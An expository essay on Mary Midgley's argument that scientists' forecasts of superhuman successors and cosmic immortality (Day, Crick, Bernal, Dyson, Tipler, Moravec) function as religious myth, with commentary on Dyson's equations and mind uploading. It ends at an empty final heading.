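# Mary Midgley's critique of machine successors and cosmic immortality as religious myth

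## What did Midgley mean by calling a scientific idea a myth or a religion?

Mary Midgley (1919–2018) was a British moral philosopher who wrote about human nature, animals and the place of science in modern life. From the 1980s onward she argued that some eminent scientists were presenting unscientific ideas to the public as science. They predicted that a superhuman species would succeed ours, or that minds would leave the body behind and live for ever. She thought these predictions served much the same purpose as a religion for the people who believed them, while relying on the authority of biology and physics.

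Midgley studied classics and philosophy at Oxford alongside Iris Murdoch, and taught philosophy at Newcastle from 1962 to 1980. She published her first book, *Beast and Man*, in 1978, when she was in her late fifties. *The Works of Mary Midgley* (Kidd, 2015) lists more than 280 items. Two of her books contain her argument about scientific prophecy. *Evolution as a Religion* (1985) deals mainly with biologists. *Science as Salvation* (1992) began as her Gifford Lectures, part of a long-running Scottish series on religion and natural theology. She gave them at Edinburgh in 1989–90, according to the Gifford Lectures' *Science and Salvation* page. A review by the theologian James Gustafson, *Scientific Dreamers and Religious Speculation* (1993), notes that this book deals more with physicists. They include Freeman Dyson, John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who proposed ways for intelligence to outlast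 ordinary biology.

Midgley called forecasts of machine successors and cosmic immortality "myth" and "religion", but she did not use either word to mean that they were false.

### Myth

A short version of the first book's argument appeared as an article, also called *Evolution as a Religion* (1987). Midgley opens it by calling evolution "the creation myth of our age". She means that evolution has great symbolic power whether or not it is true, and she says almost at once that she is not calling it a false story. She did not dispute Darwin's theory. But any account of where people came from also shapes their view of what they are, so it affects how they feel and act, well beyond its use in biology. Whether the theory is true is therefore a separate question from whether the story people live by under the same name represents it fairly. Her complaint is about that story, above all the picture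 of evolution as an escalator that carries life upward through humanity to something higher.

Midgley gives her mature account of myth at the start of *The Myths We Live By* (2003). She describes myths as imaginative patterns, networks of symbols that suggest particular ways of interpreting the world, rather than as lies or detached stories. We encounter more facts than we can attend to, and these patterns determine which ones look important before we form our official, literal thoughts. Midgley says that imagery therefore helps to select our ideas, although most people treat it as paint that a writer applies to finished ones.

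Her standard example is clockwork. Seventeenth-century thinkers admired the ingenious automata of their day and hoped to explain everything as a similar mechanism, an approach that worked well for the solar system for a time. People came to picture living things, including themselves, as the kind of thing they could build and might decide to rebuild. Midgley thinks the confident phrase "genetic engineering" reflects that picture.

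A myth in this sense can also be good. Midgley thinks the idea of society as a contract between free individuals was a proper answer to the divine right of kings, because it based authority on consent. It causes problems now because it leaves out everything outside the contract, such as foreigners, animals and coral reefs. The remedy is to reshape such a myth or balance it with others, and she doubts that anyone can simply abolish it.

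Reviewers found Midgley's use of "myth" rather loose. Sharyn Clough, reviewing *The Myths We Live By*, complained that Midgley sometimes describes myths as neutral schemes for organising experience and at other times treats "myth" as interchangeable with "ideology", without marking the shift. Even the admiring Bob Sharpe (2005), in *The Myths We Live By by Mary Midgley*, called her conception of myth "something of a catch-all conception". They have a point, because by 2003 the word covers a metaphor (the machine), a political theory (the social contract) and the claim that science can answer every question, which is an ordinary thesis that one could just call false. The narrower sense she used in 1987 is enough for her case against the forecasts. Neither sense of the word implies criticism, so Midgley needs a further argument wherever she condemns a myth.

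Midgley did not condemn myths as such, since she thought nobody could do without them. In *Science as Salvation* she calls myth-making "a vital human function" and says that the idea of reaching salvation through science is "by no means nonsense". The idea came naturally to the founders of modern science, because they saw nature as God's creation and studying it as one way to celebrate his glory, which was the purpose of souls. Later thinkers pushed God into the background but kept the rest of this world-picture. Midgley also criticizes those who claim to do without any world-picture. A companion article, *The Idea of Salvation Through Science* (1992), discusses Bertrand Russell, who held that only statements about particular items really have meaning and that wholes such as "the universe" are not real. But one must already know some chemistry to say "this is carbon". Midgley replies that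 Russell's austere view was itself an ambitious piece of metaphysics and came with a myth he had not examined.

In the same article, Midgley examines a myth proposed by Edward O. Wilson, the biologist who founded sociobiology (the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution). Wilson had openly recommended a "mythology of scientific materialism" to replace traditional religion. Midgley finds three things mixed together in it. The first is wonder at the natural world, which she calls entirely honourable and a real contribution of science to spiritual life. The second is a wild overestimate of how much Wilson's own science, or any science, contributes to understanding that world. The third is a hope of endless improvement on earth that nothing in physical science supports.

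This is why Midgley could describe herself, in *The Myths We Live By*, as "not attacking science but defending it". Gustafson warned religious readers who hoped for an attack on science that they would get no help from Midgley. She was partly worried about science's reputation. People trust scientists because they associate science with honesty, modesty and a refusal of comforting daydreams, so they do not expect superstition from them. A prophet who speaks as a scientist draws on that trust. When the promised wisdom fails to arrive, as Midgley thinks happened with Marxism and its successors, the public blames science.

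### Faith, and when it becomes a religion

Midgley's 1987 article describes faith as the "sense of having one's place within an ordered whole greater than oneself", rather than mainly the acceptance of extra propositions such as "God exists". The aims of that whole give point to one's own, so sacrifice for it can be entirely proper. A person can acquire such a faith without changing any of their existing factual beliefs. Taoism requires a new attitude to what one already knows. Marxism also involves new expectations about the future, but the attitude still matters most, and she remarks that converts who have only the new beliefs will not last long. Many people have a faith of this kind in their culture or their occupation and notice it only when something threatens it.

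Such a faith is not yet a religion, though it is one source of religions. Where a strong religion rules, it absorbs small new faiths. Where many people officially have no religion, those whose lives lack meaning seize on the new faiths, and familiar features of religion then appear unplanned. Midgley's list includes prophecies and priesthoods, ritual, heresy-hunting, sacrifice, notions of sin and salvation, and the confident promise of a heaven in the future. She says that Marxism and "evolutionism", the creed that has grown up around the biological theory, show all of these features. Her evidence does not fully support this claim, because the article documents prophecy at length and describes one scheme for a ruling caste of scientists but gives no example of sin or absolution.

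Midgley uses a story from the Second World War to consider whether these features make the creeds religions. A recruit, asked for his religion, answered "Marxist-Leninist-Dialectical-Materialist". The sergeant could not spell it and put him down as Church of England. Midgley grants that neither Marxism nor evolution is a religion in the sergeant's sense, where the practical issue is which chaplain to provide. But the recruit had not misunderstood the question, since he had named the faith he lived by.

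She then looks for a simple criterion that would exclude secular faiths from religion, and finds none. Belief in God cannot be the criterion, because Taoism and the earliest Buddhism lack it, and religions that do have gods need not regard them as creators. Nor can belief in an immortal soul, because early Judaism seems to have had no life after death, and Buddhists expect even the soul to disperse eventually.

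Midgley uses golf as a contrasting example. Someone who says that golf is his religion is probably joking, and at most means that it comes first in his life. Golf has no system of thought to justify putting it first, and devotion to it affects the rest of a person's life only by leading him to neglect it. Marxism and evolutionism do have such systems. They change how people live the rest of their lives, and their adherents seek converts.

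Midgley declines to draw a firm line between religious and secular doctrines because someone who has already decided that a doctrine is secular will not look for how religious elements have shaped it.

The word "religion" may be too broad to use as a criticism, a problem familiar to scholars of religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* separates substantive definitions, which require belief in a special kind of reality such as gods or a cosmic order, from functional ones, which look only at the role a system plays in people's lives. The theologian Paul Tillich used a functional definition, counting as religion whatever dominant concern organises a person's values. Functional definitions include nationalism and capitalism, and on some versions celebrity fandom. They can also become empty. If religion means whatever orients people in life, then everyone has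 one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that this universality follows from the definition and is not a discovery about people.

Midgley leans towards defining religion by its function, but her definition is narrower than Tillich's, which might well count a sufficiently devoted golfer as religious. Hers does not, though she leaves the boundaries of religion vague.

Midgley's article contains a better answer to this objection, though she does not present it as one. It needs no definition of religion, because it applies the standards of religion's critics. The biologist Julian Huxley had listed dogmatism and false certainty among the bad habits of religion and credited science with correcting them. In the last chapter of *Sociobiology* (1975), Wilson announced that biology should reach its peak at about the end of the twenty-first century, that a new neurobiology would give sociology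 lasting first principles, and that a "completely fair code of ethics" would have to wait for it. By Huxley's standards that is dogmatism, whether or not it is also called religion. Midgley asks what has gone wrong "if the fungicide shares the vices of the fungus". She uses the word "religion" as a guide to where such faults may lie, but her criticism rests on the particular faults she finds, because she did not think that being religious was itself a fault. Gustafson describes her as a humanist who did not believe in God but was not hostile to religion.

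Some scientists told Midgley that nobody takes these passages seriously, since everyone knows that first and last chapters are fluff for the general public. She replied that if the fluff is a kind of ritual, it is another habit that science was supposed to cure. If it is there to sell books, it is dishonest, and the general public is the group least able to discount it. She thought Plato had shown the decent way to use a myth, which is to put it at the end, say that it is a myth, and explain how it illuminates the argument. Some of her targets came closer to this than she allowed. Gustafson points out that Dyson had told his readers outright that he was mixing science with science fiction.

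### Blind and open-eyed faith

Midgley reports that people who doubted the forecasts of superhumans were usually told they lacked faith in science. They were reminded that in the early days of locomotives nobody believed a person could travel faster than twenty miles an hour, and that this disbelief had proved wrong. They were told that we should have the kind of faith that George and Robert Stephenson, the English railway pioneers, and their backers had.

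Midgley accepts that the Stephensons needed faith. She says all bold work in science and technology does, and that faith is a necessary part of science. But she disputes the comparison between the Stephensons and the prophets of a far-off technology. The Stephensons were experienced engineers who tested their work at every step. Their faith was limited, and they could to some extent give reasons for it. This faith was open-eyed, since their backers could see those reasons and form a direct impression of the men and their attitude to the work. The prophets ask for the same confidence, but they have no half-built engine for anyone to inspect, and the theories they rely on are, in her view, alien to science. She notes that Wilson himself wrote of the "blind hopes" that would keep his mythology strong.

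For Midgley, whether a project deserves faith depends on the grounds for it, not on whether it is scientific, because there is as much bad science as bad history or bad law. Those grounds can be stronger or weaker, and they can improve over time. A project that requires blind faith in one decade may have working parts in another, so a verdict reached by this test holds only for the evidence available at the time.

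### Predictions and ideals

Midgley's criticism relies mainly on a rule she states at the end of the 1987 article, that predictions are supported by factual evidence and ideals by considerations of value. A prophet may fairly offer both but must never mix them up. She thinks the tradition of scientific prophecy that goes back to H. G. Wells mixed them up from the outset. Its writers presented their chosen future as obligatory because it was going to happen anyway, and as inevitable because it was good.

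The rule forbids treating evidence that something will happen as a reason to welcome it, or treating how splendid it would be as evidence that it will happen. Predictions and values can still inform each other, since what is likely to happen bears on what is worth attempting, and what people value affects what they will do.

Midgley uses the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky as her model of someone who kept science and religion apart, though he shared much of the evolutionary faith she was criticising. He recognised the religious elements in his own outlook, worried about what it could offer people outside laboratories, and said that science deals with fact and religion with meaning. She reads Wilson as mainly wanting to know how to make converts, though she adds in a note that his later books were much better. So she did not object to scientists having a faith or saying so in print.

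Midgley finds an older version of the confusion in the Gospel of Matthew, where people do things so that the words of the prophets may be fulfilled, and again in Marxist writing. Both seem to involve a strange duty to produce the inevitable. Nobody needs to be urged to bring about something that will happen anyway, and if it needs our effort, it is not inevitable, so someone may ask whether the effort is worth making. The plan then has to be judged on its merits against other things people might do, without any appeal to destiny.

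## Why did she deny that evolution promises superhuman successors?

In 1979 the molecular biologist William Day published *Genesis on Planet Earth*, a book about the chemical origins of life. Midgley thought most of it sober and reputable. In the last chapter, though, Day predicted that humanity would split into types with different mental faculties, that these would become separate species, and that a superior species would emerge from among them, perhaps with "mechanical amplification". He said this species, which he called Omega Man, would be as far beyond our imagination as our world was beyond the first cells with nuclei, and would take part in dimensions of the supernatural that people can only yearn for.

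### Day's argument

In the passages Midgley quotes, Day argues that evolution is essentially a development of intelligence. The human intellect is probably not the end of that development, he says, so a more intelligent species should follow. He adds that the major steps in evolution have come at shorter and shorter intervals, and that if this trend continues, Omega Man could arrive in fewer than 10,000 years. Because ordinary evolution is much too slow for this, Day concludes that "Man will make him", which Midgley takes to mean genetic engineering.

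Midgley accepts that evolution is slow, and presses the point harder than Day did. Human social arrangements tend to block natural selection even in simple cultures, and more so as cultures grow more elaborate. Nineteenth-century Social Darwinists wanted to restart natural selection through eugenics and harsh commercial competition. Midgley calls their schemes futile as well as odious. Commercial competition doesn't tend to affect who has children. Nobody can identify the desirable genes or force people to breed for them, and even if somebody could, the genes would spread hopelessly slowly. She thinks the natural conclusion is to drop the idea of improving the species and make the best of the capacities people already have, including their vast powers of social adaptation.

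Day could not accept that conclusion, and Midgley thinks one of his own sentences shows why. He wrote that if evolution is to carry on "through the line of man to a next higher form", then human nature must contain the makings of Omega Man. The only support she finds for the assumption that evolution will continue this way is a wish and an "amazingly thin argument" about the shortening intervals. She does not say why the argument is thin, but one weakness is that the shape of Day's curve depends on which events he counts as major steps. Anyone who chooses the events that led to humans is likely to find them closer together towards the human end.

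### The escalator and the bush

Midgley mainly disputes Day's starting point, that evolution has a direction, which is intelligence. In her book she calls this escalator model the "escalator fallacy". Benson, in *Mary Midgley's tonic against misreading Darwin*, quotes her description of it as "a single inexorable process of improvement" that continues past humanity into "some superhuman spiritual stratosphere".

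She traces the idea to the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck and says that the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer popularised it under the name "evolution". Spencer thought that one simple law of increasing variety governed everything from lifeless matter to human society. One of his followers boasted that Spencer had worked out a theory of the whole universe, "from gas to genius", some months before Darwin and Wallace published theirs. Midgley remarks that Darwin never wanted to dispute this claim to priority. He distrusted the whole notion, avoided the word "evolution", and wrote that "no innate tendency to progressive development exists".

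Natural selection, by contrast, explains each change as a limited response to a particular environment, so evolution looks like a radiating bush, or seaweed, with no main stem. The theory explains species that stay the same or lose abilities as well as it explains species that gain them. The philosopher Anthony O'Hear gives examples of such losses in *Darwinian Tensions*. Some cave-dwelling animals are blind, though their ancestors could see, and birds in New Zealand stopped flying when they had no need to. Sight and flight use energy, and they disappear where they bring no advantage. Intelligence also uses energy, and the theory contains no law that it must keep increasing, in our line or any other.

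Midgley slightly oversimplifies Spencer. The historian Peter Bowler (2021), in *Ladders and Trees*, agrees that an older ladder, the "chain of being" running from minerals up to humanity, became a ladder of progress in the late eighteenth century, and that Darwin's branching tree later challenged it. But he says that Spencer, like the Darwinians, did not think there was only one route to the most advanced state. So a follower of Spencer need not believe in a single line leading through humanity. Midgley's complaint that Spencer turned progress into a universal law still stands. Bowler also notes that people kept trying to give the tree a central trunk to represent the main line of progress, which fairly describes what Day did.

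### Did Darwin really not say these things?

Midgley dedicated *Evolution as a Religion* "To the Memory of Charles Darwin Who Did Not Say These Things". In *Evolution as a Religion: Mary Midgley's Hopes and Fears* (2020), O'Hear criticises her attempts to clear Darwin of this sort of thinking and of any Social Darwinism. He relies particularly on *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin's book on human origins.

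O'Hear's earlier essay lays out much of the evidence. Near the end of the *Origin of Species* Darwin says that "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to progress towards perfection". In the *Descent* he describes civilised nations supplanting barbarous ones and credits natural selection with part of the success of the English as colonists. He worries that the weak and the very poor have too many children, hopes that the "inferior" will marry less freely, and wants open competition to continue so that the more gifted succeed. But he also says people must accept the bad effects of letting the weak survive, because sympathy is too valuable to give up. In a letter of 1881 he looks forward to a time when the "higher" races will have eliminated an endless number of the "lower" ones. O'Hear also reports Darwin's hope that natural selection would eventually produce people who would look back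 on him and Newton as "mere barbarians", which is a hope for superior successors, though a more modest one than Omega Man.

Other scholars read Darwin in a similar way. The economist Amartya Sen, in the London Review of Books essay *On the Darwinian View of Progress*, says that Darwin had a clear conception of progress and judged evolution's achievements by it. The historian Robert J. Richards (2009), in *Darwin's Place in the History of Thought*, goes further and argues that Darwin reconstructed nature with a final goal, man as a moral creature, and became more cautious only after the *Origin*. Midgley, according to RE:ONLINE's *Saving Darwin from Dawkins*, stressed that Darwin derived morality in the *Descent* from intelligence combined with the affectionate and co-operative motives that people share with other social animals. Her reading is a good answer to the claim that Darwin portrayed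 people as purely selfish, but it does not address the passages on race and marriage.

So O'Hear seems to be right about the history, and the dedication goes too far. This only slightly weakens her case against Day, because O'Hear agrees with her about the theory. He calls Darwin's line about progress towards perfection "something of a non sequitur", and says that natural selection strictly implies only fitness for a particular environment. If Darwin sometimes believed in the escalator, he had no more justification for it than Day did.

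### More intelligent in what way?

Someone could drop the appeal to evolution and simply propose to build a more intelligent being. The Nobel prize-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg asked "what stops us making supermen?" and answered that the main obstacle was not knowing the biochemistry of the thing to be made. Midgley thinks he skipped a much larger obstacle, which is that nobody can say what the thing is. She asks whether the factory should turn out a super-Einstein, a super-Buddha, a super-Napoleon, or some highest common factor of them all "designed by a committee", and where "the superwomen come in".

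She says that people who want to build supermen usually avoid the question by assuming that more intelligence is simply better and that intelligence tests measure what they want more of. She replies that the tests measure cleverness, which is useful, but its value depends on the aims of whoever has it. Clever people can be as weak and wicked as stupid ones, and cleverness makes wicked people more dangerous. In ordinary speech, intelligence also includes imagination, sensibility, good sense and decent aims, which are too complex to show up in a test. She returned to the measurement of intelligence in her last book, published in 2018.

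The choice of scale affects Day's history as well as his forecast. In *Sociobiology*, Wilson placed four groups of social animals on "pinnacles" above the rest: colonial invertebrates, social insects, nonhuman mammals and humans. He admitted that cohesiveness, altruism and co-operation decline along the series. Someone who cared most about those qualities could draw an escalator going down. O'Hear reports that Darwin made much the same point in a letter, writing that we may see intelligence as the chief mark of progress but a bee would no doubt choose something else.

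Midgley also denies that intelligence, as the testers define it, is a distinct trait with its own gene or genes. She calls it a convenient compromise used by social scientists, no more a single biological package than speed is in racehorses. This is the weaker part of her argument, and the racehorse comparison undermines it. Breeders have selected horses for speed for centuries without needing a gene for it. A quality can depend on many genes and still respond to breeding, and people who build machines don't need genes at all. Her point about aims doesn't depend on biology, so it applies to a clever machine as much as to a clever person.

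### What the project would be for

Advocates of building supermen often appealed to destiny. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote that people could expect "major efforts to improve the nature of man himself" within ten thousand years if they avoided blowing themselves up or being "overrun by rabid anti-science fanatics". Taken strictly, this is a milder claim than Day's, since Crick predicts efforts, not success. But Midgley sees in it the argument that intelligence ought to, will and must go further, but that its fate is now in our hands. Since nobody can have a duty to bring about the inevitable, the project has to compete with other things that people might do.

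Midgley thinks a programme to breed or engineer superhumans would be a poor priority. It would come far too late to help with urgent problems such as famine, the arms race and the erosion of the biosphere: "People are not fruit flies: they take twenty years to grow up." She also rejects it as a long-term aim. Such aims, she argues, should be valuable in themselves, like perpetual peace or human brotherhood, which people can already practise to some extent. A superman is at best a means to some other goal, and people would have to settle on that goal before starting work, which she expects to take indefinitely. Meanwhile, the project would use up resources and encourage people to leave their problems for the superpeople to solve.

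The complaint about slowness applies only to biological successors, since engineers can revise a machine without waiting for it to mature. A means can also be well worth having if it serves many goals, as literacy does. Midgley would presumably reply that greater cleverness serves bad goals equally well. That is a reason to care who controls it, but it does not show that the project is irrelevant.

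Finally, she objects that the ideal leaves nearly everyone out. Dobzhansky, whose own hope for Omega Man was more humane, was also troubled by this. If small elites make most of the intellectual and spiritual advances, he asked, are "the multitudes" superfluous? He concluded cautiously that they are more than manure for the flowers of elite culture. He reasoned that reaching the summit takes a multitude of climbers, so those who fail and are forgotten have not lived in vain, provided they tried to climb.

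Midgley calls this "a strangely Nobel prize-bound view", and asks in what spirit anyone could complacently write it as the epitaph for almost the whole human race. But Dobzhansky ended up siding with the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, whose final ideal, as Midgley describes it, is for all of humanity to achieve brotherly love. She had doubts about Teilhard too, but people can at least start practising brotherly love today. Day and Crick do not consider the position of non-scientists. Scientists would design the superman in the laboratory in "their own improved image", and she cannot see what anyone else would get out of it.

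O'Hear observes that Midgley's own, more holistic view of nature has religious overtones. He says in the *Preface* (2020) to the volume containing his paper that he ends with positive remarks about her "holistic, quasi-religious vision". Midgley would hardly have minded the description, since she thought that reverence for the thing studied might even be a necessary part of the scientific spirit. She admired this reverence in Dobzhansky, who stressed how little science has achieved compared with what there is to know. Crick, by contrast, reported a feeling among scientists that "within a few generations we shall have got to the heart of the matter". The religious overtones would count against Midgley only if she had presented her vision as a result of biology, as she accuses Day of doing with his.

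### Can a lesser mind design a greater one?

Midgley's boldest objection is that even if people could agree on an ideal, "the idea of the lesser designing the greater seems incoherent". A child could not invent an adult, she suggests, nor could a fool invent a genius or a crook an honest person. She then says that people project their faults into their work, and that the more ambitious the work is, the more glaring the faults become. The first claim is about ability and the second is about character and ideals, and they have fared very differently since 1985.

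The claim about ability now looks wrong, because people have built a model that settled a question left open for eighty years. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (The Decoder, May 2026).

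A defender of Midgley could say that a talent for geometry does not make a greater mind, which is correct on her own account of intelligence. But this defence is awkward, because if minds cannot be ranked on a single scale, there is nothing incoherent about people making something that surpasses them at geometry, then at something else, and so on through a long list.

Her examples mislead because they suggest that a maker must first have the finished product in mind. The people who trained the OpenAI model did not need to know the disproof beforehand. Darwin's theory, which Midgley accepted, already offered a precedent, since it holds that people who can do geometry descend from animals that could not and that had no plan to produce them. She might answer that natural selection is not design, but training a model is not quite design in her sense either, because the engineers choose a method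 and a test of success and then find out what they have made.

The test of success is also why her claim about faults and ideals survives. Mathematicians can check a proof they could never have found, but nobody has a comparable way to check that a new being is wiser or kinder than its makers, who would have to judge it by their own ideas of wisdom and kindness. She probably overstates the difficulty in the case of the crook, who may know what honesty is and want it in his accountant. Faults that makers do not recognise as faults are harder to keep out. Midgley says we know just what faults we would find in a superman built in some previous century. Darwin was humane by the standards of his time, but a superman built to his specifications in 1871 might well have shared his views on the "lower" races.

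## What did she find wrong with plans for minds to outlive biology and the stars?

While Day and Crick hoped for a better kind of human, the physicists Midgley discusses in *Science as Salvation* hoped for minds that could exist without a human body, and eventually without the sun. She summarises their plans briskly and not always fairly, so this section starts with what the physicists themselves wrote.

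### Bernal's new species

J. D. Bernal, then a young Cambridge scientist, described much of the programme in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), before anyone had built an electronic computer. He imagined people moving into hollow globes about ten miles across, built mostly from asteroids and powered by sunlight. As the globes multiplied and competed for light, some colonists would leave for other stars. Bernal thought stars wasted their energy, so the colonists would turn them into "efficient heat engines". With good management, he thought, the universe could probably last many millions of millions of times longer.

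Bernal expected bodies to change as well. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bernal, J D*, he imagined people becoming part machine and later joining their brains together. Scientists and like-minded experts, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would change first and become in effect a new species. The old humanity might keep the Earth as "a human zoo", managed so cleverly that its inmates would not know they were in one. Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance". He also saw obstacles, since science needs recruits from the rest of the population and most scientists would be shocked at the idea of abandoning mankind.

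### Dyson's calculation

Freeman Dyson acknowledged Bernal's influence, according to *Pork Pie in the Sky* (1992), an editorial on Midgley's book in the journal *Philosophy*. In *Time Without End* (1979), Dyson asked whether life could last for ever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He was answering the physicist Steven Weinberg, who had written that the more comprehensible the universe seems, "the more it also seems pointless".

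Dyson first had to decide whether consciousness depends on the actual molecules in a brain or only on their structure. If it depends on the molecules, life needs warmth and liquid water and ends when the fuel runs out. Dyson assumed that structure is enough, a "working hypothesis" he adopted because he was a philosophical optimist. Life could then move into other materials, perhaps a cloud of electrically charged dust.

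He next assumed that an exact copy of a creature, adapted to a colder environment, would have the same experiences more slowly. At half the temperature it would live at half the speed. The time it experiences therefore depends on its temperature θ as well as on the clock:

u = f ∫ θ dt

Here u counts moments of consciousness. The constant f is set so that a creature at 300 kelvin, roughly human temperature, has one moment per second. The power it uses is

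m = k f Q θ²

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and Q is the creature's complexity, meaning the number of bits of information it must process in each moment. Dyson put Q at about 10²³ bits for one person and 10³³ for the human species. Temperature enters twice because a colder creature has fewer moments per second and also spends less energy on each. At half the temperature it needs a quarter of the power, so each moment costs half as much.

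Growing colder alone can't make a fixed store of energy last a society for ever, because the society also has to get rid of its waste heat. Dyson showed that the most heat a body can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the heat it produces falls only with the square. Below about (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² kelvin, where N is the number of electrons available to radiate, it produces heat faster than it can lose it. For present humanity, using every electron in the Earth's biosphere, the limit is 10⁻²¹ kelvin. A society that can't cool below its limit can't reduce its power use below a certain minimum, so any fixed store eventually runs out.

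Dyson's way round this was hibernation. A sleeping society can all but stop its metabolism while its radiator goes on shedding heat. If it is awake for a fraction g of the time, the two formulas become

u = f ∫ g θ dt

m = k f Q g θ²

In Dyson's example, the fraction of time the creatures are awake (g) and their temperature (θ) both shrink in proportion to t^(−3/8). Their moments of consciousness then arrive at a rate proportional to t^(−3/4), so the total number grows without limit. Their power use falls as t^(−9/8), so the total energy they use is finite. When the universe is ten thousand times its present age, they would be at about 9.5 kelvin and awake about 3% of the time. A society as complex as ours would need 6 × 10³⁷ ergs from now to eternity, which Dyson compares to what the sun radiates in eight hours.

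Dyson also wanted these descendants to remember their past, since he thought immortality hardly worthwhile if they had to erase memories of their origins to make room for new ones. Because the number of available atoms limits a digital memory, he suggested an analogue one, such as the angle between two stars, which observers could measure to more digits as the universe expands.

### The Omega Point and Moravec's robots

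Dyson found no escape in a closed universe, which stops expanding and collapses, but John Barrow and Frank Tipler based their scheme on that collapse. Midgley quotes a passage from their book, *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), that describes an Omega Point at which life will have gained control of all matter and forces and "stored an infinite amount of information". In a footnote, they add that a modern theologian might wish to call life in that state omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient.

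The philosopher John Leslie explained the mechanism in his London Review of Books review of Tipler's later book, *The Physics of Immortality*. The universe would collapse unevenly, and our descendants would draw energy from the unevenness. Events would speed up without limit, so an infinite series of thoughts could fit into a finite time. Tipler added that future computers would simulate everyone who had ever lived, and that an accurate enough simulation of a dead person would be that person, resurrected.

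The roboticist Hans Moravec expected his revolution much sooner. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, quotes Moravec's prediction in *Mind Children* (1988) that our DNA "will find itself out of a job". Robots would win the evolutionary race, but people could join them by uploading their minds to computers. The result would be a "supercivilization" spreading out from the sun and "converting nonlife into mind".

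There is no clear evidence that Midgley wrote about Moravec. Her 1992 article discusses Dyson, Barrow and Tipler but doesn't mention him, and his name isn't in her book's chapter titles or the editorial's list of her targets. Later writers, such as the religion scholar Robert Geraci, linked his robots to religion. Any application of Midgley's objections to Moravec below is an inference.

### What accelerating expansion did to the plans

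In 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, worked out what this would mean for Dyson's plan. If a constant energy of empty space drives the acceleration, space keeps a faint background radiation that never cools. A radiator cannot stay colder than this background without a refrigerator, which uses more energy than it saves. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts.

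Krauss and Starkman argued that hibernation would fail even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating. The sleepers need an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to mend it. A finite memory also has to erase things to make room, and erasing uses energy. A society that erased nothing could go on reshuffling the same data, but they would not call that life. They still thought civilisations could last more than 10⁵⁰ years.

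*The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson himself as saying that his scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, though it says that analogue computers would save his core argument from Krauss and Starkman's criticism. Whether the acceleration will continue depends on the nature of dark energy, its unknown cause. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) judged that life could not last forever under most of the competing models of dark energy.

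Tipler's theory is in more trouble, because it needs the universe to collapse. Tipler told Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that he had wrongly expected the acceleration to come during contraction, and called this "the worst mistake of my life". He still defends the Omega Point, arguing that endless expansion would let black holes evaporate completely, which would break a basic law of quantum theory, so the universe must end before that happens.

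Midgley's book came out in 1992, so her case did not depend on any of this. If anything, Dyson's defeat slightly weakens her charge against him, that prophets of far-off technology rely on theories alien to science, because he stated his assumptions clearly enough for other physicists to show where they fail. But measuring the expansion could not show whether life in his cold universe would be worth having.

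### What the information would be for

Midgley complains that Barrow and Tipler never explain why it would be good to store all this information. Following Aristotle, she says that "storage is for use" and so cannot be the aim of anything, "let alone everything". She pictures Dyson's descendants waking from hibernation to "do mathematics and talk quietly about it to each other".

The objection works well against the Omega Point passage, which presents the storage of information as the climax of cosmic history. It works less well against Dyson, who wanted memory for the sake of "new worlds to explore". Tipler's later book also offers more than storage, since Leslie reports that it promises the resurrected moral improvement and bodily pleasures.

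Midgley suspects that the real point of these plans is to avoid death. She says these writers hold that life has no meaning now unless our species will go on for ever. Dyson's opening lecture does not go that far, though he clearly prefers an inexhaustible universe to Weinberg's pointless one. Tipler comes closer. He disliked Dyson's future because minds of finite complexity must eventually repeat their thoughts, which he thought would make existence "pointless". Leslie replied that a pleasure is just as good when it is repeated. This also supports Midgley's view, since if a stretch of life keeps its value however often it has happened before, it is hard to see why it should lose that value because life will one day stop.

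### Are people computer programs?

Midgley calls the idea that people are "really the same as computer-programs" a groundless superstition. She barely argues the point in her article, but recommends Thomas Aquinas, who took from Aristotle the conviction that soul and body are continuous, as are feeling and reason. On that view, a mind cannot be moved from its body into something else.

Functionalists reply that what makes a state a pain or a belief is what causes it and what it causes in turn, rather than what it is made of. They can agree that the mind is not a separate thing carried by the body, because they think of it as something the body does. But on their view, a different body that did the same things would have the same kind of mind.

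Moravec's best-known illustration is an operation in which a robot surgeon models a thin layer of your brain while you are awake and gives you a button that switches between the tissue and the model. When you notice no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until your skull is empty and your mind is running on a machine. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes his conclusion: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly."

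The operation makes it hard to say at which layer the person would disappear, and the button cannot settle this. The surgeon builds the model to produce the same signals as the tissue, so the patient would report no difference even if some experience had been lost.

In *Colonising the Galaxies*, the philosopher Graham Oppy rejects Tipler's version outright. He says that a computer emulation of a person is a perfect representation of something made of flesh and blood but is not itself flesh and blood, and he concludes that nothing in the computer is conscious. This isn't obvious, though Oppy treats it as if it were. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a simulated addition really is an addition, and functionalists think consciousness is more like addition.

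Oppy is more persuasive on survival. He accepts that the far future might contain robots that work just as he does. But there could be many of them, with no causal connection to him, and he sees no reason to regard any of them as himself. The New Atlantis essay adds that an uploaded self, with different memory, senses and speed of thought, might resemble its human original about as much as an adult resembles a baby.

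These doubts about survival weaken the promises of Tipler and Moravec, who offer survival to people now living, but they do not affect Dyson's calculation, which needs only conscious descendants. Midgley also describes those descendants as "computer programs" running on cosmic dust. However, the calculation requires only that structure can carry consciousness, and Dyson thought digital memory would not be good enough for them.

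### Pigs, power and the Earth

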